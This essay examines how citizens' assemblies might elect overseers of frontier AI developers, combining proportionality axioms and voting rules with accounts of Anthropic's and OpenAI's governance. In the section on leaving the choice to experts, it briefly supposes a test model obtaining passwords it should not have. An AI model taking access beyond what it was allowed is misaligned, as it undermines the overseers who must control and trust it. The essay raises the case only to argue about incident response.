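# Citizens' assemblies that choose overseers for frontier AI developers: what the axioms of proportionality and monotonicity guarantee

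## What the assembly would do, and the terms needed to judge it

A citizens' assembly is a body of ordinary people, drawn by lot, who hear evidence on a public question, deliberate, and then decide or recommend what to do. Ireland has held them nationally, the European Union across the continent, and many cities on local matters. Political theorists and policy writers now propose them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. The developers of these systems are a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

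Such an assembly could choose overseers, people with the power to inspect a developer, advise it, appoint some of its directors or block its decisions. At present, developers and governments mostly settle questions of oversight among themselves. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) describes a safety body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building with their own money, and complains that the public has not voted on any of it. No assembly drawn by lot is known to have chosen the overseers of an AI developer.

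There is no track record to study, so the natural place to look for guarantees is social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Theorists state precise fairness conditions, called axioms, and prove which voting rules meet them. Such a proof covers every possible set of ballots, including those not yet cast.

### What an overseer can do

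"Oversight" can mean very different amounts of power. One form is the power to inspect, which the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission over general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *Article 92* summary, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access to the model, including its source code. Anthropic and OpenAI have made a similar voluntary pledge to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) doubt that these pledges are enough, because evaluators who are engaged by the labs and apply the labs' own thresholds cannot reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government.

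An adviser can only recommend. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* examines the design choices a company faces when it sets up an ethics board and how they affect the board's ability to reduce risk. The most important choice here is whether the company must follow the board's advice. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also relies on voluntary cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that such cooperation does not guarantee any action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's own.

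The power to appoint directors gives influence over the company's own decisions, because directors vote on them. US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed giving the government a version of this power. Under his plan, as described in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the government would take 50% of the stock in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and with it equal representation on their boards.

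The strongest power is to block a release. Fortune (2025) reports that a four-person panel at OpenAI can halt the release of systems it finds unsafe. OpenAI describes the arrangement more modestly, saying that the panel oversees launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. The European Commission's *Article 93* text extends to models already on the market, allowing the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall one.

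These differences affect how much power a seat among the overseers gives its holder. A minority of the assembly with one seat out of five can obtain company documents if any single overseer can demand them, but if the overseers block releases by majority vote, the other four can outvote it. The axioms of committee elections cover who gets the seats, not what the holders can do with them.

### The procedure in four steps

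Organisers draw the assembly by lot. The members hear evidence and deliberate, with help from AI systems. Someone settles the list of candidates. The members then vote, and a committee rule turns their ballots into a set of winners.

The draw is called sortition, which means selection by lot, usually with adjustments so that the panel matches the population on chosen traits. Kalaycı and Micha (2026), in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, describe the usual method, in which organisers reserve a fixed share of places for each age group or occupation, for example. This controls each trait separately but leaves combinations of traits to chance. An assembly can have the right numbers of young people and farmers but no young farmers. Reserving places for every combination is impractical, since six traits with three values each make more than 700 groups. Kalaycı and Micha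 therefore use a more general standard. If the population has n people and the panel has k places, a group of q × n/k people should have a claim to up to q places. On a panel of 100, that is one place for each one percent of the population.

The assembly discussed here differs from most in its second step, when it elects a board. Most assemblies make recommendations, which the authorities then take into account, and DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, describes the members as looking for common ground that a supermajority can accept. Electing a board does not require common ground. Deliberation may bring members closer together, but the axioms matter because some disagreement may remain. If half the members still want one sort of overseer and a fifth want another, the vote can elect overseers of both sorts.

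AI systems can take part in the deliberation as mediators or delegates. An AI mediator summarises, drafts or facilitates for people who still decide for themselves. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, for example, helps large groups find statements they can agree on. An AI delegate speaks or votes on behalf of a particular person, so it can affect the vote directly, whereas a mediator can affect it only through what members believe. Even so, a mediator is not neutral. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* cites an investigation by The Economist of 25 frontier models, which found that the models' values were often more extreme than those of the average respondent in the 88 countries of the World Values Survey, and that the models compress the range of human moral opinion.

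The candidate list, the third step, contains the people the assembly may vote for. A government, a panel of experts, the public (through petitions) or the developers might draw it up. The proposal closest to this procedure combines several of these sources. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected citizens choose three "constitutions", the documents that set out how an AI model should behave. The options would come partly from the frontier labs, partly from research organisations, and partly from public submissions with at least 100,000 signatures. The council would choose documents rather than people, but a list of candidate overseers could draw on a similar mix of sources.

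### Ballots, quotas and axioms

The last step needs some vocabulary from voting theory. A committee is the fixed-size set of winners of an election, which here is the board of overseers. On an approval ballot, a voter marks every acceptable candidate without ranking them. On a ranked ballot, the voter puts the candidates in order, as Scottish voters do when they elect local councillors by the single transferable vote. Ranked ballots give more information, because a voter may approve of both a favourite and a grudging compromise, and an approval ballot records the two identically. Approval ballots are easier to fill in when the names are unfamiliar, and they make the mathematics simpler, so most of the argument can use them.

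The quota is the number of voters who together deserve one seat. Unless otherwise stated, it is the Hare quota, which is the number of voters divided by the number of seats.

An axiom is a condition that a voting rule should meet in every election. Proportionality axioms specify which groups of voters must have representation, and how much. Dong and Peters (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, treat each of these axioms as a test that sorts an election's possible committees into those that are proportional and those that are not. A rule satisfies the axiom if it always picks a committee that passes the test. Dong and Peters call the tests "proportionality notions" and keep the word "axiom" for conditions on the tests themselves, but most writers call the tests axioms too.

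Theorists agree most widely about what should happen when voters fall into separate camps, each approving its own candidates and nobody else's. In that case, as Dong and Peters put it, every camp should get at least its lower quota, which is its fair share of the seats rounded down. A camp with 31% of the voters in a ten-seat election should get at least three seats, provided that it has at least three candidates, a condition that matters a great deal.

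### A hundred members and five seats

Suppose an assembly of 100 members fills 5 seats from a list of seven candidates, so the quota is 20. Fifty members approve a1, a2 and a3, thirty approve b1 and b2, and the remaining twenty approve c1 and c2. For example, the fifty might trust engineers from industry, the thirty might trust consumer lawyers, and the twenty might want people who would stop a risky training run.

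The most obvious rule is to elect the five candidates with the most approvals. Each a-candidate has 50, each b-candidate has 30 and each c-candidate has 20, so a1, a2, a3, b1 and b2 win.

| Members | Candidates they approve | Fair share of seats | Lower quota | Seats if the five most-approved win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | a1, a2, a3 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 30 | b1, b2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | c1, c2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

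The twenty make up exactly one quota and agree completely about whom they want, but none of their candidates wins a seat. If the list had included two more candidates, a4 and a5, and the same fifty members had approved them, their candidates would have taken all five seats, and the other half of the assembly would have had none.

This rule still has the advantage of collecting the most approvals in total, 210 across the five winners against 180 for a committee of a1, a2, b1, b2 and c1. If the job is purely technical and the members disagree only about who is competent, choosing the most widely trusted candidates is sensible. The case for proportionality depends on the members disagreeing about what overseers should care about, such as how much risk is worth taking and who should bear it. Such disagreement seems almost certain for a board with the power to block releases.

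Lower quota is also a fairly loose requirement. Of the 21 ways to pick five names out of seven, 16 give every camp its lower quota, because the guaranteed seats add up to four and the fifth can go to any remaining candidate. Lower quota therefore allows both the committee a1, a2, a3, b1 and c1 and the committee a1, a2, b1, b2 and c1. In the first, the fifty hold three of the five seats and can win any majority vote among the overseers, even though they are only half of the assembly. In the second, no camp can do that alone.

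Monotonicity axioms compare two elections rather than examining one. Committee monotonicity requires that nobody lose a seat when the committee grows. Support monotonicity requires that a winner who gains support, with nothing else changed, remain a winner. Electing the most-approved candidates, the rule that shuts out the twenty, meets both axioms as long as ties are broken in a fixed order. Adding a sixth seat elects the sixth-ranked candidate and keeps the first five, and an extra approval can only move a candidate up the ranking.

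### Two ways an axiom can fail

The rule that denied the twenty a seat violates the axiom, as anyone can show by writing down the ballots. The remedy is to use a proportional rule. Dong and Peters mention one, the Method of Equal Shares, which always gives a group like the twenty its seat and has been used in real elections over public budgets.

The rule can also satisfy the axiom without the axiom protecting anyone, because the axiom's assumptions about the voters or the candidates are false. Dong and Peters model an election as a set of voters, their ballots, a set of candidates and a number of seats. The model takes all four as given, and the axiom relates the winners to them without restricting how they came about.

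Suppose whoever settles the list removes c1 and c2 before the vote, leaving five candidates for five seats. Every rule, including the Method of Equal Shares, must then elect a1, a2, a3, b1 and b2. This is the same committee as before, and it leaves the same twenty members unrepresented, but it no longer violates lower quota, because lower quota guarantees a camp seats only if the camp has candidates to fill them.

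False ballots have a similar effect. Suppose c1 and c2 are candidates again, and AI delegates fill in the ballots. The delegates misjudge twenty of the thirty members who favour b1 and b2, and mark a1, a2 and a3 for them instead. The count is then 70 ballots for the a-candidates, 10 for the b-candidates and 20 for the c-candidates. Ten is less than a quota, so the axiom requires no seat for b1 or b2. A committee of a1, a2, a3, c1 and c2 therefore passes, even though the thirty members who favour b1 and b2 make up a quota and a half and would approve none of its overseers.

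The draw can also produce an unrepresentative assembly. If people who distrust AI companies decline the invitation more often than others do, the committee may be proportional to the assembly's hundred members but not to the population.

An audit of the count would catch none of this. Checking a committee against the ballots is easy, and for some of the main proportionality axioms a computer can do it quickly even in large elections. But the auditor would be checking the winners against a list and ballots that were already wrong, and would correctly report that the rule had worked.

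## How overseers are chosen now, and proposals to let citizens choose

The best-known bodies that oversee large technology companies mostly choose their own members. A company or its founders pick the first members, and those members, or a committee of them, pick later ones. Anthropic's version is the best documented, partly because the company had to describe it to investors when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026.

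### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It holds a single special share, Class T, mainly to elect and remove directors. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing, before the company announced the trust in 2023. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect new ones. But they must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement for Anthropic.

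The trust could at first elect one director out of five, and its share of the board grew with time and fundraising. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors made up a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), counts seven board seats in the company's charter, of which the trust fills four, common stockholders two and preferred stockholders one. The trust lost its majority in May, when one of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned, and it still had not replaced him in early October. His departure left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has the deciding vote in a tie.

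The trust has also had vacancies. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees: Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and Stubbs. The fifth seat came free in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He had joined the trust only in January (Anthropic, 2026). A trustee who might later work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if nothing about Cuéllar's move was improper.

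The founding trustees included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who left in 2024. None of the current four comes from that field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may be the right mix, but only the trustees' votes count. Members of the public who want a safety researcher on the trust cannot vote for one, so there are no public ballots to which a proportionality axiom could apply.

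The trust's power is indirect. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes it as able to stop company decisions, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They give advice and choose directors. They also get advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and loops interprets this notice as a chance for their directors to vote no. The trustees can request information from the company, though Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality.

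Anthropic's founders would control the other seats. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes plans to issue one "Class F" share to an entity that its seven co-founders own. That share would carry 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. Because the trust and the founders could together elect the whole board, public shareholders would have almost no say. The trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from a Nasdaq rule requiring an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

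Suppose the 100-member assembly described earlier chose Anthropic's five trustees, and the winners were a1, a2, a3, b1 and c1. That committee gives every camp its lower quota. If the trustees decide by majority vote, the three a-trustees can pick all four of the trust's directors, who form a majority of the company's board. The fifty members who favour the a-candidates would control the board, while the other fifty would have two trustees and no directors.

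Even if the trustees used a proportional rule, a group with a fair share of the trustees would not be guaranteed a fair share of the directors. With five trustees and four directors, the quota is 1.25 trustees. The three a-trustees are therefore entitled to two directors, but b1 and c1 each fall short of a quota and are entitled to a director only if they agree on one.

### The dispute over the stockholders' override

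Critics have long objected that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a failsafe, arguing that the trust is an experiment and that people rarely get such things right on the first try. The critics reply that the company has kept the trust agreement private and has not said how large the supermajority must be. They also argue that stockholders might never need to use this power, because trustees who know about it may avoid any decision that would provoke the stockholders.

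Defenders have some good answers. The required supermajority grows as the trust gains power, so the override becomes harder to use. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Amazon and Google, two investors with a great deal of money at risk, are among the main holders of a class of stock that normally has no votes. Loops found no override in the company's charter, which requires the trust's consent to convert the trust's share into ordinary stock, and presumes that the override is in the unpublished trust agreement. Defenders can also fairly argue that a power can be real even if others can override it under strict conditions. A legislature can override a president's veto, for example, but presidents still use vetoes effectively.

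Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which shifts the concern from outside investors to the company itself. If that is right, the people the trust is supposed to check can undo the check, provided enough of them agree. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint entity for 90 days, whereas the trust's share does not expire, so the balance should eventually move towards the trust. Until then, the developer's founders and staff could overrule trustees chosen by an assembly. Counting the assembly's votes fairly would not prevent this, but a law might, or a clause requiring the assembly's consent to any change in the trust.

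### OpenAI, Meta and the state

When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the nonprofit that had controlled it, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the new company's directors. The foundation's directors choose their own successors. They also choose the members of the Safety and Security Committee, a four-person committee of the foundation's board that can delay a release. At the time of the conversion, its chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who sat on the foundation's board and could observe meetings of the company's board.

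OpenAI's history also shows that overseers can hold a formal power without being able to use it effectively. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as they were entitled to do. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within a week Altman was back and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Overseers chosen by citizens would face the same pressure. They might withstand it better because they could point to a public mandate, but nobody has tried this arrangement.

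Boards that fill their own vacancies face another objection. Fortune (2026) reports on a paper about the "Ben & Jerry's risk", named after the ice cream company. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. According to the paper, such guardians may harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they were meant to achieve. The paper focuses on investors, but the public also cannot replace members of a self-selecting board who go wrong. An assembly that voted at the end of each term could replace them.

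Meta's Oversight Board is an earlier attempt to solve a similar problem, though it rules on appeals about content on Meta's platforms and does not oversee AI development. Under the board's charter, Meta picked the first co-chairs and then chose the other initial members jointly with them. A committee of the board now selects new members, and the trustees of the fund that pays for the board formally appoint them. Anyone, including Meta, may propose a candidate. Frazier complains that the board still consists of elite lawyers, former policymakers and leading figures from civil society, with no direct connection to the platform's users. Letting anyone propose candidates evidently does little to change who ends up on a board if the existing members make the choice.

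Meta, then called Facebook, had previously let all its users vote on some of its policies, but the scheme collapsed because too few took part. That failure is an argument for an assembly drawn by lot, which needs a hundred attentive people rather than mass turnout.

Governments can also choose overseers themselves and place them inside companies. In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, an AI policy publication. The draft has one Republican backer. It would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department, whose head the president appoints. Citizens would therefore influence the choice only through national elections, in which AI oversight is one issue among many.

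### Four proposals for giving citizens a part

Frazier's council of citizens is one of several proposals that would give the public a more direct role. Landemore, a political theorist, wants a worldwide consultation in three stages. Advocates of "election by jury" want randomly selected citizens to choose public officials of all kinds. One Project, an organisation that the Asana co-founder Justin Rosenstein helped to start, calls for a Global AI Assembly in its programme *How to Make AI Serve the Public*.

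| Proposal | Who draws the citizens | Who may nominate | What citizens choose | What power follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frazier's council | No body named | Frontier labs, research organisations, members of the public with 100,000 signatures | Three model constitutions | A lab must adopt one to win federal contracts |
| Landemore's consultation | Nobody at first, since users of AI platforms take part; the United Nations convenes the final assembly | Nobody; participants' answers feed a draft | A global constitution for AI | Moral and diplomatic pressure |
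| Election by jury | Presumably the state, as for trial juries | Presumably anyone eligible for the office | Public officials | The full legal power of the office |
| One Project's assembly | A new international body | No candidates | Goals and red lines | Experts turn them into standards, which governments and others enforce |

Of the four proposals, only election by jury has citizens choose people, and its advocates did not design it specifically for AI developers. In the other three, citizens choose or shape texts. This difference affects what a proportional vote could achieve.

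Frazier's council would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. Experts from government and industry would prepare the briefing material, with a central role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models. CAISI would also check that the submitted constitutions were complete and posed no undue risks, but it would not choose among them. Developers would thus supply some of the constitutions and help to brief the people choosing among them. The chosen constitutions would last two years, and the next council could keep, amend or replace them.

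Choosing three documents from a list is a committee election with three seats, and for 100 councillors the quota is 33⅓. If 34 of them wanted a very cautious constitution, a proportional rule would make it one of the three. But each lab may adopt whichever of the three it prefers, so if every lab chose another one, the 34 councillors' choice would have no effect. A lab could also adopt a constitution it had submitted. Frazier deliberately gives labs this freedom and also lets them ignore the council if they give up federal contracts, which Frazier expects few to do. On a board of overseers, by contrast, every winner serves, and no developer can pick the one it likes best.

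Landemore's plan gives up some representativeness to gain speed. In the first stage, AI companies would use their own products to ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do and who should govern it. Language models would turn the answers into an interim draft within months. In the second stage, people would deliberate live online, with AI facilitators. In the third, local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. Landemore admits that the interim draft would have limited legitimacy, because users of AI platforms are not a fair sample of humanity and the labs control the models that summarise their answers.

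The resulting constitution would resemble the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments that ignored it would damage their reputations and might lose access to joint safety research or supplies of chips. Landemore argues that existing experiments make the first stage credible. In 2025, for example, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. That shows a company can collect answers at such a scale, but it is much weaker evidence that the company should collect them when the subject is who governs it.

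One Project proposes that citizens' assemblies set the goals and the unacceptable risks, and that a technical body of experts, accountable to the assemblies, write the standards. Enforcement would include control over the supply of advanced chips, existing laws such as the EU's AI Act, lawsuits, and public ownership of shares in AI companies. One Project leaves open who would appoint the experts, which is the main question for anyone designing a board of overseers. A similar question applies to the shares, because a governing stake in a company normally brings votes on its directors. One Project wants "democratic institutions" to exercise those votes, and an assembly could do so by electing directors.

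Election by jury is the proposal closest to a citizens' assembly that chooses overseers. Jurors would serve for one to three weeks with pay, and service would ideally be compulsory. They would hear the candidates make their cases and criticize one another's, question the candidates, deliberate, and hold a binding vote. Grand juries in the US state of Georgia already do something similar when they appoint members of some county ethics, election and water boards.

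Its advocates claim that random selection aligns a small jury perfectly with the public, but that depends on how the draw works and who turns up. They also favour score voting, in which each juror rates every candidate, for example from 0 to 5, and the highest total wins. They estimate that 24 jurors using this method could give voters over 90% of the satisfaction that the best possible choice would.

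That may be a good way to fill one post, but when there are five to fill it can shut out a minority, just as electing the most-approved candidates does. If the hundred members in the earlier example rate their own camp's candidates 5 and all others 0, the twenty who favour c1 and c2 again elect nobody.

A proportional rule also weakens the advocates' argument about bribery. They assume that each attempt to bribe a juror has a 5% chance of being reported, independently of the others. Someone who approaches 14 jurors then has a slightly better than even chance of getting caught, and someone who approaches 30 has a 79% chance. In an assembly of 100 where a majority takes every seat, a briber needs 51 members and faces a 93% chance of exposure. Under a proportional rule with five seats, 20 members are enough to secure one seat, and the chance of exposure falls to 64%. One seat is worth less than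 five, but a developer that mainly wanted a sympathetic listener in the overseers' meetings could buy one more cheaply, so an assembly that votes proportionally needs better protection against bribery.

### The case for leaving the choice to experts

The case against citizens starts from the work that overseers do. Suppose a developer discovers that a model in testing has obtained passwords it should not have. Within hours, someone must find out what the model did and whether it could do it again, and decide whether to shut anything down. A citizens' assembly takes weeks or months to convene and brief, and most of its members would lack the knowledge to interpret the logs. Sharing the details with a hundred people and their facilitators would also be risky, because the details could help an attacker.

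These are strong points, and supporters of assemblies largely accept them. One Project assigns evaluating risk to expert panels and compares its assembly to the US Congress, which does not approve individual military missions. It also says an assembly can produce policy in weeks, which would be quick for a legislature but is far too slow to respond to an incident.

Experts may also be better at recruiting. Anthropic's trustees can privately approach a former central banker or a leading physicist who might not agree to have their rivals cross-examine them in front of a jury.

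One sensible response is to divide the tasks between assemblies and experts. Assemblies are well suited to questions about values, such as how much risk a society will accept and what it wants in return, because they can take their time and no expert has special authority to answer such questions. An assembly could also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether they kept to them. Experts would still diagnose the problem and could respond quickly within those limits.

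Choosing overseers does not fit neatly into either half of this scheme, but two of the three objections, the need for speed and the need for secrecy, mostly do not apply. They are good reasons to have experts serve as overseers, but not to let experts or developers choose the overseers. The choice happens on a schedule, so it can take weeks without harm. It also requires little secret information, since the members would judge people by their careers, public statements and answers to questions.

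The objection about technical knowledge is harder to dismiss, because members need to tell who could diagnose a misbehaving model, even if they don't need to do it themselves. Advocates of election by jury reply that people can often recognise skills they lack, citing research in which patients and student pilots identified good practitioners from the way they communicated. They also cite the Intelligence Squared debates, where an average of 32% of the audience reportedly switched sides. In a 2009 debate on whether the Catholic Church is a force for good, the vote in favour fell from 678 to 268.

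The debates are weak evidence for this purpose. They show that listeners change their minds, but the numbers would be the same if audiences were rewarding the better performers (the winning side in 2009 included Stephen Fry and Christopher Hitchens). The research on patients and pilots is more relevant, although a patient usually gets some feedback on whether a treatment worked, while an assembly choosing people to prevent rare disasters would get hardly any.

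So it seems reasonable to let experts judge competence and citizens judge everything else. In the earlier example, experts could certify that all seven candidates understand the technology well enough to do the job. A proportional vote would then settle how much weight each camp's outlook should have, since experts have no special standing to decide that. But whoever certifies the candidates gains some control over the list, and a strict enough test of "competence" could remove c1 and c2 just as a developer's veto could.

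Citizens are also well suited to reviewing overseers' work, and the assembly's lifespan should reflect that. An assembly that elects overseers and then disbands cannot remove one who turns out to be too close to the company. Anthropic's trustees can at least reconsider one another every year. Drawing a new assembly at the end of each term would let citizens judge the old overseers and choose the next ones at the same sitting. To do that well, the members would need to know what the overseers did in the most important incidents, which also have the most sensitive details. Someone with clearance, other than the overseers up for re-election, would have to decide how much to tell them.

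## Theorems on proportional committees

In the example, lower quota guarantees a seat to the twenty members who favour c1 and c2 because the assembly splits into camps with no candidates in common. Real members' approvals will overlap, since someone who trusts consumer lawyers may also trust one of the engineers. Theorists have therefore looked for axioms that still make sense when camps overlap, and for voting rules that satisfy them.

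### Justified representation and its stronger versions

The axioms all start from the quota q = n/k, where n is the number of members and k is the number of seats. They differ in how much agreement they require within a group and in what the group may then demand. Below, W is the committee and uᵢ(W) is the number of people on it whom member i approves.

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposed the weakest of them, justified representation (JR). JR requires that if at least q members all approve the same candidate, at least one of those members approves someone on the committee. The five most-approved candidates, a1, a2, a3, b1 and b2, fail this test because none of the twenty approves any of them. The committee a1, b1, b2, c1 and c2 passes, although half of the assembly approves only one of its five overseers.

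The same paper defines a stronger axiom for larger groups, extended justified representation (EJR). If a group contains ℓ quotas of members who all approve the same ℓ candidates, at least one member must approve at least ℓ winners. The fifty contain two quotas and agree on three candidates, so EJR requires at least two a-candidates and rules out the committee of a1, b1, b2, c1 and c2.

The axiom requires only that one member of a group be satisfied, but it applies to every subgroup as well. If the other members still make up ℓ quotas, one of them must also be satisfied. The same argument applies until the members who fall short make up fewer than ℓ quotas.

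In *Proportional Justified Representation*, Sánchez-Fernández, Elkind and colleagues (2016) thought it more natural to ask what the group receives collectively. Their axiom, PJR, requires ℓ winners who are each approved by someone in the group. They show how this differs from EJR with an example of eight voters and four seats. Four candidates have two supporters each, with no overlap. Four of the voters, one supporter of each candidate, also approve two further candidates. Electing the first four candidates gives every voter one representative and every representative two voters. The four voters who share two further favourites are half of the electorate. Together they approve all four winners, so the committee passes PJR, but each of them approves only one winner, so it fails EJR.

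PJR is a reasonable axiom for a board of overseers if a citizen mainly needs somebody on the board who will listen, since one approved overseer may then be enough. If the board takes votes, EJR is the better test, because a citizen with two allies on the board is better off than a citizen with one. EJR also gives much stronger guarantees than PJR about how many winners the average group member approves, as Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues show.

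| Axiom | Groups with a claim | What the committee W must provide |
|---|---|---|
| JR | At least q members who all approve some candidate | uᵢ(W) ≥ 1 for some member i |
| PJR | At least ℓq members who all approve the same ℓ candidates | At least ℓ winners, each with the approval of some member |
| EJR | At least ℓq members who all approve the same ℓ candidates | uᵢ(W) ≥ ℓ for some member i |
| PJR+ | At least ℓq members who all approve one losing candidate | At least ℓ winners, each with the approval of some member |
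| EJR+ | At least ℓq members who all approve one losing candidate | uᵢ(W) ≥ ℓ for some member i |
| Core | At least tq members, for any set T of t candidates | uᵢ(W) ≥ uᵢ(T) for some member i |

The two axioms with a plus sign come from Brill and Peters (2023), in *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting*. Their complaint about EJR and PJR is that large groups rarely agree on several candidates, so the axioms often demand very little. The plus versions ask the group to agree on only one candidate, provided that this candidate lost. (Dong and Peters trace the difference between PJR and PJR+ to monotonicity.)

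A small change to the 100-member example shows what EJR+ adds. Suppose an eighth candidate, d, joins the list, and both the thirty and the twenty approve d. The committee a1, a2, a3, b1 and c1 still passes EJR, because the fifty members who approve d have no other candidate they all approve. But they make up two and a half quotas, and each of them approves only one winner, so the committee fails EJR+. This failure reveals a real mistake, because replacing b1 with d would give the twenty a second approved overseer, while the thirty would still have one and the other fifty would have as many as before.

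EJR+ is also easier to check than EJR. For each losing candidate and each ℓ, an auditor counts the candidate's supporters who approve fewer than ℓ winners. The committee fails if any count reaches ℓq. For d and ℓ = 2, the count is 50 and the threshold is 40. No such shortcut is known for EJR, where the auditor may have to search through a huge number of possible groups.

The last axiom in the table, the core, comes from cooperative game theory. A committee is in the core if no group of members could take its fair share of the seats and fill them so that every member of the group strictly prefers the result. Unlike EJR, the core does not require the group to agree on the people it proposes. Some members may approve of one half of the proposed overseers and some the other half, as long as each member gets more approved overseers than in the original committee.

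In the original example, with seven candidates and separate camps, JR accepts 19 of the 21 possible committees, and every other axiom in the table accepts the same 16 that meet lower quota. Even the core rules out no others. If several camps together were large enough to claim a set of overseers they all preferred, at least one camp would be large enough to claim its preferred part of that set alone, and lower quota already rules that out. The six tests are easy to pass in this example, since a committee drawn at random from the seven candidates would have a 76% chance of passing them all.

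The core is stronger than EJR, but it does not imply EJR+. With d on the list, the committee a1, a2, a3, b1 and c1 is in the core, even though replacing b1 with d would leave no one worse off. The fifty supporters of d are enough to claim two seats. Each already has one approved overseer, so each would gain only by approving both of the people they proposed, and at most thirty of them approve any given pair of candidates.

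### Two rules applied to the same ballots

The Method of Equal Shares treats the election as a purchase. Every member starts with a budget of 1, and a seat costs one quota, here 20. A candidate's supporters split the cost equally, except that anyone who cannot afford an equal share pays whatever they have left. In each round, the rule elects the candidate whose supporters would each pay the least.

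The fifty buy a1 for 0.4 each and then a2 for another 0.4, which leaves them 0.2 each, or 10 in total, not enough for a3. The thirty buy b1 for two-thirds each and also have 10 left in total. The twenty spend everything on c1. The method has filled four seats, and no group can afford a fifth.

Organisers need a completion step to fill the remaining seat. The group of fifty and the group of thirty each have half the price of a seat left over. One common approach is to raise everyone's budget until another candidate becomes affordable. Three a-candidates would cost each of the fifty 1.2, while two b-candidates would cost each of the thirty 1.33, so a3 would win the seat and give the fifty a majority of the board. A completion step that favoured smaller groups would elect b2, which would also satisfy the axioms. Whoever writes the rules should therefore choose this step before anyone knows the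 ballots.

Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, always fills every seat. It scores every possible committee and elects the one with the highest total. Each assembly member adds 1 to a committee's score for the first of its candidates they approve, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third, and so on. Because these contributions shrink, a group that already has several overseers has less influence over the next seat.

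| Seats for a, b and c | PAV score | Total approvals | Axioms it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | 141.7 | 200 | None |
| 2, 2, 1 | 140 | 180 | None |
| 3, 2, 0 | 136.7 | 210 | All six |
| 2, 1, 2 | 135 | 170 | None |
| 1, 2, 2 | 125 | 150 | All but JR |
| 3, 0, 2 | 121.7 | 190 | All six |

PAV therefore elects three a-candidates, one b-candidate and one c-candidate, but by a thin margin. Once each camp has its lower quota, a3 would add 50 × ⅓, or about 16.7, and b2 would add 30 × ½, or 15. With the weights 1, ⅓ and ⅕, the two would tie. But Aziz and colleagues proved that, among rules that differ from PAV only in their weights, none guarantees EJR except PAV itself, which uses Thiele's original weights.

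The Method of Equal Shares and PAV both satisfy EJR+. The Method of Equal Shares has been used more in practice, since several cities in Poland, Switzerland and the Netherlands use it to divide public budgets. For a small board, though, PAV has the better guarantee. Peters (2025) proved in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* that every PAV committee is in the core when there are seven seats or fewer, for any ballots and any number of candidates. The Method of Equal Shares can choose a committee outside the core when there are seven seats.

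A laptop can quickly find the best committee under PAV in an election of this size, because even 30 candidates for five seats make only 142,506 possible committees to score. The usual complaint about PAV, that this search can take impractically long, applies to large elections.

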